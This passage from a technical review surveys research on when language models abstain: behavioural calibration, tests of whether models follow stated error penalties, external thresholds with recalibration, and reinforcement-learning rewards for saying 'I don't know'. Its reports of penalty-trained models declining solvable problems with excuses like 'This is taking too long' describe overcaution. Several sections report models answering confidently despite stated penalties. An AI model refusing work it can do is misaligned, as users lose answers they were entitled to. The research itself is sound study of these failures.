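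A fixed threshold is unfair to a model that can adjust its caution, so the tester has to repeat the questions at different thresholds to find out what the model can do. Kalai and colleagues call the desired result *behavioural calibration*: at every stated threshold t, the model answers if its probability of being right is above t and otherwise says "I don't know". A tester can check this from the accuracy and error rates at each threshold, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

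I-CALM plots selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) against the abstention rate for every prompt tested on GPT-5 mini. The points lie close to a single curve, with lower risk at higher abstention rates. The prompts therefore differed mostly in how cautious they made the model, and a user could choose a point on the curve to suit the stakes. Such plots also let researchers compare two methods fairly, at equal coverage.

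Leaderboards rank models by a single number, and reducing a curve to one number again requires an arbitrary choice. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* averages scores over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with a smaller check at six thresholds from 0.60 to 0.95. All these thresholds are stricter than AA-Omniscience's 0.5, so the average favours cautious models.

Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight doesn't remove the problem. A model that doesn't adjust to the stated threshold gets the same share C of the questions right and the same share E wrong at every threshold τ. If a correct answer earns 1 − τ points and a wrong one earns −τ, the model's average score is (C − E)/2, which is half its net score at λ = 1 and the same as its score at the single threshold of 0.5.

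The average does reward a model that adjusts well to the threshold. On a question where its guess is 70% likely to be right, a model that always answers scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average. A model that answers only at thresholds below 0.7 scores 0.7²/2 = 0.245, because it abstains when the stated penalty for an error is too high.

The scale of the points also affects an average across thresholds, although it makes no difference at any single threshold. In Kalai's form, an error loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 99 points at t = 0.99, so the strictest thresholds dominate the average. If the range extends all the way to t = 1, the average loss for a model that keeps making errors has no limit. Two leaderboards could therefore use the same questions, models and thresholds, and reward the same policy at each threshold, but still rank the models differently because they scale the points differently.

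## Whether models follow a stated cost

Stating a penalty for errors on a test only helps if it changes which questions a model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini barely reacted when I-CALM's prompt raised the penalty from 1 to 100. When other researchers varied the stated penalty for dozens of models, most hardly responded, and those that did mostly missed the stated threshold.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

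Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with a set-up they call RiskEval. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the prompt. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being right if the penalty is 0.1, but only when that chance is above 99% if the penalty is 100.

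The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Abstention rates and the models' stated confidence stayed almost flat as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the optimal rule to the model's stated confidence. The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores allow for the size of the penalty, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

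| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score from the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The rule improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below 0. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0, probably because its stated confidence was so low that it would decline almost every question under the rule. Its improvement shows that it should have answered far less often, but not that its confidence was a good guide to which questions to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often stated near-certainty in wrong answers, which the rule then kept.

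For the same reason, agreement between a model's decisions and its stated confidence is a poor measure of quality. A model that always claimed to be certain and always answered would match the optimal rule 100% of the time. At these penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match rate of the ten models, at 62%.

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their prompts offered "I don't know" as a reply, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and told the model to maximize its expected reward. A control version stated no penalty.

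On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. They got 85% to 96% of the problems right without a penalty. Even a model that gets 96% right averages −0.04 points per problem if it answers everything at a penalty of 25 (0.96 − 0.04 × 25), and −3.04 at a penalty of 100. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, "I don't know" was one of five listed options. No model chose it in about 70,000 replies, although the models' error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

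Some models did abstain more often when the penalty was higher on GPQA's much harder science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

A model can also discuss the penalty in its reasoning and then ignore it. In one GSM8K problem about two people's salaries, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the wording was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest answer given the 5-point penalty, and then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues list this as a wrong answer, but it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the question. Errors in an answer key matter a great deal when penalties are large. If the key wrongly rejects 1% of answers and the penalty is 100 points, a model that makes no mistakes loses an average of 1 point per question, which cancels out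 everything it earns.

### Separating the option to abstain from the threshold

A model that abstains more after a prompt states a threshold may be following the threshold or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested these explanations separately. Its main prompt used wording from the April 2026 version of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, so the threshold for answering is t. The prompt also explicitly instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, so the model doesn't have to work out the threshold from the scores.

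The study gave 500 short factual questions to the 12 versions of small open models described earlier, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

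The extra line greatly raised abstention at every threshold. But when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although under the rule it should have risen.

Neither prompt works for a pub quiz writer who needs t = 0.5 or a plaque engraver who needs t = 0.9. When the prompt includes the line, the models decline more than 90% of both users' questions. Without it, they answer most questions from both users, and the engraver gets slightly more answers than the quiz writer.

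An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, so it could hide a response to the threshold. But the study also tested eight other open models, including two with 32 billion parameters. Four of these eight abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, and raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Changing the wording had much larger effects than changing the threshold. All the prompts below call for the same policy, except the one without a threshold.

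| Prompt at t = 0.75 | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule and a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original scoring rule | 20% |
| Errors lose 3 points, "I don't know" scores 0 | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| If you don't know, say "I don't know" (no threshold) | 55% |
| Original scoring rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

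The "I abstain" line tells the model how to abstain and also restricts the form of its reply, and the experiment could not fully separate the two effects. Telling the model how to abstain probably matters more, since abstention fell when the prompt asked for a short reply but rose when it suggested "I don't know" without restricting the form.

The study also measured how often models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which should never happen if a model's confidence in the answer stays the same. Without the "I abstain" line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did it on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may have occurred because changing the stated threshold changed the model's confidence.

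With the line, reversals fell to 2.0%, but mainly because the models declined nearly every question. The final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions even at t = 0.5. That would be the right policy for a model that assigned almost all its answers a less than 50% chance of being right. When forced to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time, so some of the answers were probably worth giving.

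A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model declines the right questions. On 200 harder questions at t = 0.75, without the extra line, the final OLMo 3 declined 88%, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. The larger OLMo 2 32B beat the always-abstain baseline by 0.33 points per question on the main set with an error penalty of 3. But it declined between 36% and 40% of the questions at every threshold, so its usual abstention rate happened to suit the test.

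### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, the study gave each model a question, the model's own answer, a stated probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then either gave the answer or abstained.

If a model follows the rule, the threshold affects only some of these choices. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, it should give the answer when t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. At 40%, it should abstain in both cases. The study measured how much more the threshold affected choices it should change than choices it shouldn't. A score of 1 means the model followed the rule perfectly, and 0 means the threshold had no effect. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

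A model that responds gradually can score low on this scale even if its cut-offs are correct, so the study also estimated the cut-offs. When t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-off for the final OLMo 3 rose only from 0.55 to 0.68, and the cut-off for the final Tulu 3 fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

The models did better when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question and candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when they saw their own answers. So they could apply the rule to some extent, but mostly failed to when they saw a real answer. One reason may be that Tulu 3 gave its own judgement of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. This doesn't explain OLMo 3's weak response, because that model relied mainly on the stated probability.

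Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on just 20 questions with their own answers in view. But when they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line. Applying a threshold to a number in the prompt seems to be a different skill from applying it to one's own uncertainty.

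### Teaching the threshold

The study then tried to train the final OLMo 3 to follow the threshold, using 2,276 trivia questions. It estimated the model's probability of being right on each question. The target response in training was an answer when this estimate was above the threshold t, and "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later version with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares both versions' coverage on new questions with the coverage of a program that applies the training rule directly.

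| | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Training rule | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1.4% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Its training data contained few examples of answering at a high threshold, because only 3.3% of the questions called for an answer at 0.9.

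Training on four thresholds worked much better. Coverage fell steadily as t rose, and the share of questions with reversed decisions dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model beat the always-abstain baseline at 0.4 and 0.6, neither of which it had seen in training, but not at 0.75. It still failed a test set in advance, because at each new threshold its decisions matched the training rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well as the rule for the stated one. The improvement comes from a single training run that also used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not fully explain it.

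Both versions depended heavily on the wording they had learned. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at t = 0.75 raised the coverage of the four-threshold version from about 6% to 93%. When the prompt stated a penalty in points, this version's coverage rose slightly with the penalty, from 39% at 1 point to 40% at 3 points and 43% at 4 points.

The same training with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5 7B. In one run, its score at the unfamiliar threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question, so OLMo 3's failure doesn't show that models can't learn to follow a threshold.

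All these experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most used models with 8 billion or fewer. They covered only short factual questions. In three model families, the larger model responded more to a supplied probability, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

### Experiments in which models responded

The April 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues includes a case study of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that all four abstained more as the stated threshold t rose, but scored below the always-abstain baseline at both 0.75 and 0.9. With errors penalised by t/(1 − t) points, their scores ranged from −0.31 to −0.05 per question at 0.75 and from −1.50 to −1.01 at 0.9.

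The lower scores at 0.9 partly reflect the larger penalty, which rises from 3 points to 9. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but not enough. On the scale used in the prompts, where a correct answer always earns 1 and an error 0, they scored 0.01 to 0.08 points lower at 0.75 than if they had always abstained, and 0.10 to 0.15 lower at 0.9.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also describes an earlier experiment by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in a way that maximized their scores. They made better choices when deciding whether to answer was a separate task, or when the procedure split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

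GPT-4o responded strongly to a stated threshold in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. For each of 1,000 four-option factual questions, the prompt told it to choose an answer and privately rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100. It was to give the answer if the rating was above the threshold, and abstain by asking a better-informed model for advice if the rating was below. As the threshold rose from 0 to 100, GPT-4o abstained more, and the answers it gave were more accurate. The threshold and the model's own confidence had about equally strong effects on its decisions.

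The effective cut-off was much stricter than the stated one, however. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, adjusted to match its accuracy. By their estimate, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both numbers in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would reach this point at 80%. At 54% confidence it gives roughly zero, so GPT-4o would abstain about half the time even if told to answer everything. The private rating may have been lower than the researchers' measure, which would account for some of this caution.

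Given the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, Gemma's abstention also depended on its confidence. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold with favourable wording, but not that it usually does.

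The same paper provides the best evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. The researchers found a direction in Gemma's internal state that separated questions it was more confident about from those it was less confident about. With no stated threshold, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. Pushing its state towards low confidence raised this to as much as 66.5%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma therefore has an internal confidence signal that affects whether it answers. When a model like this doesn't follow a stated threshold, it may be failing to compare this signal with the threshold.

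### What could explain the difference

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. GPT-4o and the four frontier models all abstained more when the threshold rose, which meets a lenient standard. The results are much closer under a stricter standard, which requires a model to abstain at the right point. GPT-4o was far too cautious, and the frontier models did worse than they would have by declining every question.

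The form of the instruction may also matter. RiskEval and the prompts of Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty, which a model must convert into a threshold before deciding whether to answer. The prompt for GPT-4o gave the threshold directly and told the model to rate its confidence first. But neither feature is enough alone. The small open models ignored thresholds stated directly, and the RiskEval models still answered nearly everything when told to use their confidence.

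The difficulty of the questions probably explains another part. GPT-4o never chose "I don't know" on MedQA, but it did so on a fifth of GPQA questions at the highest penalty. On the multiple-choice factual questions, it abstained 47% of the time even at a threshold of 10%. A model that follows the rule would still answer every question if it were nearly certain of each answer. High confidence can't explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% and it still answered questions when the rule required more than 90%.

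Written reasoning might also make models less likely to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues asked models to think step by step before answering, whereas GPT-4o had to output a single digit in the threshold experiment. A model that has worked through a problem may tend to keep its result rather than abstain, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the salaries. The evidence is thin. On 100 questions, a version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length abstained 3 percentage points more often at t = 0.9 than at 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance.

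None of these studies varied all of these features on the same large models, so the relative importance of the features is unknown. The newest commercial models in the studies came out in late 2025, and later models may respond differently.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software apply the threshold. The model then supplies only an answer and an estimate of its chance of being right, as a classifier does under Chow's rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested a simple version:

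1. The model gives its best guess and may not abstain.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the question and its guess, and chooses between "True" and "False". The software records the probability it assigns to "True".
3. The software *recalibrates* this score, replacing it with the share of similarly scored guesses that were right on questions with known answers.
4. The software shows the guess if the new figure is above t, and otherwise shows a refusal.

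With this method, a higher threshold can never lead to more answers. The table compares the method with the "I abstain" prompt for the 12 small models. Scores are points per 100 questions above the always-abstain baseline, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. The last column gives the score for showing every correct guess and no wrong ones.

| t | Coverage: prompt | Coverage: software | Score: prompt | Score: software | Score: perfect choice |
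|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

At t = 0.5, the quiz writer would get answers to nearly half of the questions instead of 7%. All 12 versions scored higher with the software at this threshold. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. At 0.9, the engraver gains almost nothing, because these models are rarely 90% likely to be right.

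Most of the gain at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. In a comparison of equal numbers of answers, those with the highest "True" scores were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than those the models chose to give under the "I abstain" prompt, and this difference could also be due to chance. Even so, the software adjusts the number of answers to suit the threshold, which the prompt failed to do.

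Recalibration is essential. When the software used the raw "True" scores at t = 0.75, it scored 10 points per 100 questions less than it would have by always abstaining. RiskEval's version of the optimal rule also used the models' uncorrected confidence, which may be why all ten models stayed below the baseline.

The correction needs a fair number of questions with known answers. For the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, it scored below the baseline on average with 100 labelled questions, slightly above it with 200, and only a little better with 2,540. The correction also takes an extra query for every answer.

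### Moving the threshold to new questions

These results used known answers from the same datasets as the test questions. When the study instead recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the software answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored 6.6 points per 100 below the always-abstain baseline. That score implies that about 52% of the answers it showed were right, when more than 75% had to be right to beat the baseline. The "I abstain" prompt, which uses no labelled data, scored 0.5 points above the baseline.

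Moving in the other direction made the software too cautious, which did less harm. At t = 0.5, it still beat the prompt by 10.4 points per 100 questions, and at t = 0.75 there was no clear difference between the two.

Recalibration moves the cut-off but never changes the ranking of a model's answers. A correction learned on familiar subjects can therefore assign 80% reliability to a score that is only 50% reliable on obscure ones. If users start asking about new subjects, the operator would need fresh labelled questions to notice the error.

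*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tried to improve the ranking itself by training a separate checker. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times and marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong. They trained a second copy of the model to predict these marks from the question and answer alone, then recalibrated its predictions on another 500 questions. They left the answering model unchanged. For comparison, they recalibrated the original model's "True" scores on the same 500 questions.

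| Method and dataset | Coverage | Selective risk | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores, TriviaQA | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained checker, TriviaQA | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| Own scores, NQ-Open | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Trained checker, NQ-Open | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

The figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and always abstaining scores 0. On TriviaQA, the software showed about 50% more answers with the checker than with the model's own scores, with a lower error rate. The biggest change came at 0.85, where it showed only 2 of 2,000 answers with the model's own scores and about 21% with the checker. Of the answers shown with the checker, 89% were right.

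The additional labelled answers alone can't explain this improvement, because the result on TriviaQA barely changed when the researchers used all 8,000 to adjust the model's own scores. The checker had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the original model could.

The checker, which was trained and recalibrated on TriviaQA, did not transfer well enough to be useful on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. It ranked answers there better than the model's own scores did, but at a threshold of 0.85, about a third of the answers it accepted were marked wrong.

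Some of those marks were probably mistaken, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. With ChatGPT's help, one person reviewed 150 replies from the two datasets and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. After these corrections, the checker kept its advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, its score rose to −0.4 points per 100 questions, which is too close to 0 to tell whether showing any answers was better than showing none.

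## Building the cost into training

Software that applies a threshold from outside doesn't change how the model itself behaves. A developer can instead train the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The usual method is reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than human raters, checks answers against a key, so a guess earns no extra reward for being pleasing.

### How a reward changes behaviour

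Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. A program gives each reply a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's own reward. The difference is the reply's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely.

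Suppose two of eight replies are right, four are wrong, and two are abstentions. The table shows the advantage of each kind of reply under three rewards.

| Reward (right, wrong, abstain) | Group average | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, −1, 0 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1, −3, 0 | −1.25 | +2.25 | −1.75 | +1.25 |

The first row is a two-way reward, which gives abstentions and errors the same reward of 0. They therefore have the same advantage, and training makes both less likely whenever the group contains a right answer. If the group contains none, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on the model. The other rows are three-way rewards, which encourage abstention here because only a third of the model's attempts are right, below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

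Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derived the average strength of this push for a group of n replies. If an abstention earns 0 and an error loses λ, the push towards answering a question is

(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (1 + λ)(p − t),

where h is the probability that the model attempts an answer, p is the probability that an attempt is right, and t = λ / (1 + λ) is the answer threshold. The direction is the one Chow's rule requires. But the push vanishes if h is 0 or 1, because no group then contains both an answer and an abstention to compare. Training therefore can't teach abstention to a model that never tries it, and it can't bring back answers that have disappeared.

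Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its rewards vary, and this can cancel the penalty. If seven replies abstain and one is wrong, the advantages are the same whether the error lost 1 point or 100. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 analysis by Che and colleagues that found that when few replies attempt an answer, the division turns any penalty into an effective penalty of 1 and moves the threshold to 0.5.

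### Training that rewards only correctness

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, a version of Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. They often filled in missing facts and gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

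A two-way reward would have this effect, but these two models learned mainly by imitating written reasoning, so they aren't a direct test of the reward. Tülu 3 is a better test, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, made the model abstain less often.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

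R-Tuning, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use rewards. The developer asks the model a set of questions, replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and trains the model to reproduce the new labels. The procedure includes no penalty for errors, so the developer can't set how cautious the model should be.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues used this method to prepare a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 2B, for reinforcement learning. Granite got 46.8% right on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, so more than half of the labels would become "I don't know". Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time, and Jha and colleagues blame this excess for the method's poor results.

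On MATH, the set of competition problems, abstentions accounted for only part of the drop in accuracy. Even when later training penalised abstentions almost as heavily as errors, and the model abstained on only 5.4% of the problems, it got just 25.2% right, compared with 49.6% for the original model.

R-Tuning's results also depend on the model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked well on two of its test sets with Qwen3-8B but was the weakest method tested with Llama 3.1 8B.

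### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues call their three-way reward Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, with λ fixed throughout a training run. They used this reward to train the versions of Qwen3-1.7B in the cascade described earlier on 80,000 logic puzzles, a third of them hard. They also trained a version with λ = 20.

With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 10, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

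A caption in the paper's appendix instead gives an error rate of 10–15% for penalties of 10 and above, which must be a mistake. The model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when each error lost 20 points, which is impossible if more than about 2% of its answers were wrong.

The model trained with λ = 10 also came close to abstaining on every puzzle. Around step 80, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it declined only about 10% of the easy ones but still more than 95% of the hard ones.

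The MATH experiment used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the two hardest levels of problems.

| Training penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 11.44% | 0.08% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.25% | 6.13% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 6.05% | 8.16% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 5.23% | 12.96% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 95.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the first point of penalty, which removed 5.2 errors per 100 problems and lost only 0.9 right answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but lost 19 right answers.

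A model's behaviour only loosely matches the penalty λ it was trained with. At an error penalty of 5, the model trained with λ = 1 scores 56.4 points per 100 problems, while the model trained with λ = 5 scores 55.7. The λ = 1 model also wins at a penalty of 2. An operator should therefore train models at several penalties and keep the one that scores best at the penalty users face.

The models mostly declined difficult problems. The model trained with λ = 1 usually declined 154 of the 2,538 test problems. The unpenalised model got 33.6% of its attempts at those 154 right, well below the threshold of 50%. The model trained with λ = 10 usually declined 878 problems, on which the unpenalised model was right 75.2% of the time, below the threshold of 91%. On average, declining was better than using the unpenalised model's answers.

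Some abstentions were clearly needless. The paper lists three logic puzzles that the unpenalised model solved in at least 98% of its attempts, but that the model trained with λ = 10 declined between 69% and 78% of the time. In one attempt, the model trained with λ = 10 followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised model and stopped just before the solution.

The models' explanations for giving up were often doubtful. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the model cited the time or effort involved, as in "This is taking too long", and in 14% its reasoning had reached an impasse. The reward gave both kinds 0 points, so it could teach the model when to decline but, unlike Abstain-R1's reward for correct explanations, did not encourage it to give a sound reason.

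### One model for several penalties

A pub quiz writer and a plaque engraver would need different penalties, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model for MATH by drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

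Training with random penalties rewards a model only weakly for using the stated penalty. If the model ignores it, its average reward is the same as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values, so it can make most of its progress by learning a single level of caution. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than one given the varying penalties.

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their separate models with a single model trained using RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method for teaching a model to state its confidence accurately. Software then showed only the RLCR model's answers whose stated confidence reached the answer threshold. With λ = 1, the separately trained model scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems. With λ = 10, it scored 18.6 points more, because it got 62.9% of the problems right, compared with 42.7% for RLCR, at almost the same error rate.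 The comparison may understate how well RLCR can do, since the software used the stated confidence without recalibrating it. RLCR also has the advantage that one model can serve all users.

Training affected how often the model abstained far more than a prompt did. Before any penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B medical questions from MedMCQA and stated a penalty of either 1 or 5 in the prompt. The model abstained 6.6% of the time at the lower penalty and 5.9% at the higher one. After training with those penalties, the rates were 46% and 93%.

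### Rewards that vary with difficulty

TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. It is the same as Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1, so its answer threshold is 0.5.

Pan and colleagues object that this treats all questions as equally difficult. They propose an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are correct. Abstaining then earns 1 on a question the model never gets right and −1 on one it always gets right.

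This doubles the size of the incentive but doesn't change when the model should abstain. An attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when 1 − 2p > 2p − 1, that is, when p < 0.5. The general formula gives the same result. With λ = 1 and γ = 1 − 2p, the threshold is t = (1 + 1 − 2p) / 2 = 1 − p, and p exceeds 1 − p only when it is above 0.5.

| Chance of being right | Average from answering | Gain from abstaining, fixed reward | Gain from abstaining, varying reward |
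|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The fixed reward therefore already reflects difficulty, through the average score from answering. Neither reward suits the engraver, who needs a threshold of 0.9. An abstention reward of 2t − 1 would set any threshold t, and Pan and colleagues mention a method that uses such a reward. However, according to Mohamadi and colleagues, a version that stated t in the prompt did not adapt to t.

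Using the varying reward directly in GRPO can also lower the advantage of right answers. Suppose a group contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The share of attempts that are right is 1/6, so each abstention gets a reward of 0.67 instead of 0. This raises the group average from −0.5 to −0.33 and lowers the advantage of the one right answer, the reply that training should encourage most. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points and a combined measure of missed and needless abstentions improved by only 0.15.

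TIAR keeps TruthRL's reward and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention after calculating the advantages. This still encourages abstention when p is below 0.5 and discourages it when p is above 0.5. On AbstentionBench, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with almost the same average accuracy. That is close to the even split expected from two equally good methods, and each result comes from a single training run.

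### When a penalty acts on average accuracy

When Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, its behaviour was much cruder than the question-by-question decisions that a three-way reward teaches in principle. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, a model that answers every question averages 0.701 − 0.299λ points, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The average is zero when λ = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with penalties above and below this critical value and tested it on 500 new problems.

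| Penalty λ | Relative to the critical value | Answer threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | A quarter | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | Four times | 0.90 | At least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. Below the critical penalty, it kept answering most of the problems it had too little chance of solving. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which it should have answered at a threshold of 0.90.

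This can happen because the same model answers every question. An update based on one question also changes how willing the model is to answer others, especially those that call for similar changes to its parameters. If every question calls for the same change, training can only raise or lower the model's willingness to answer all of them at once.

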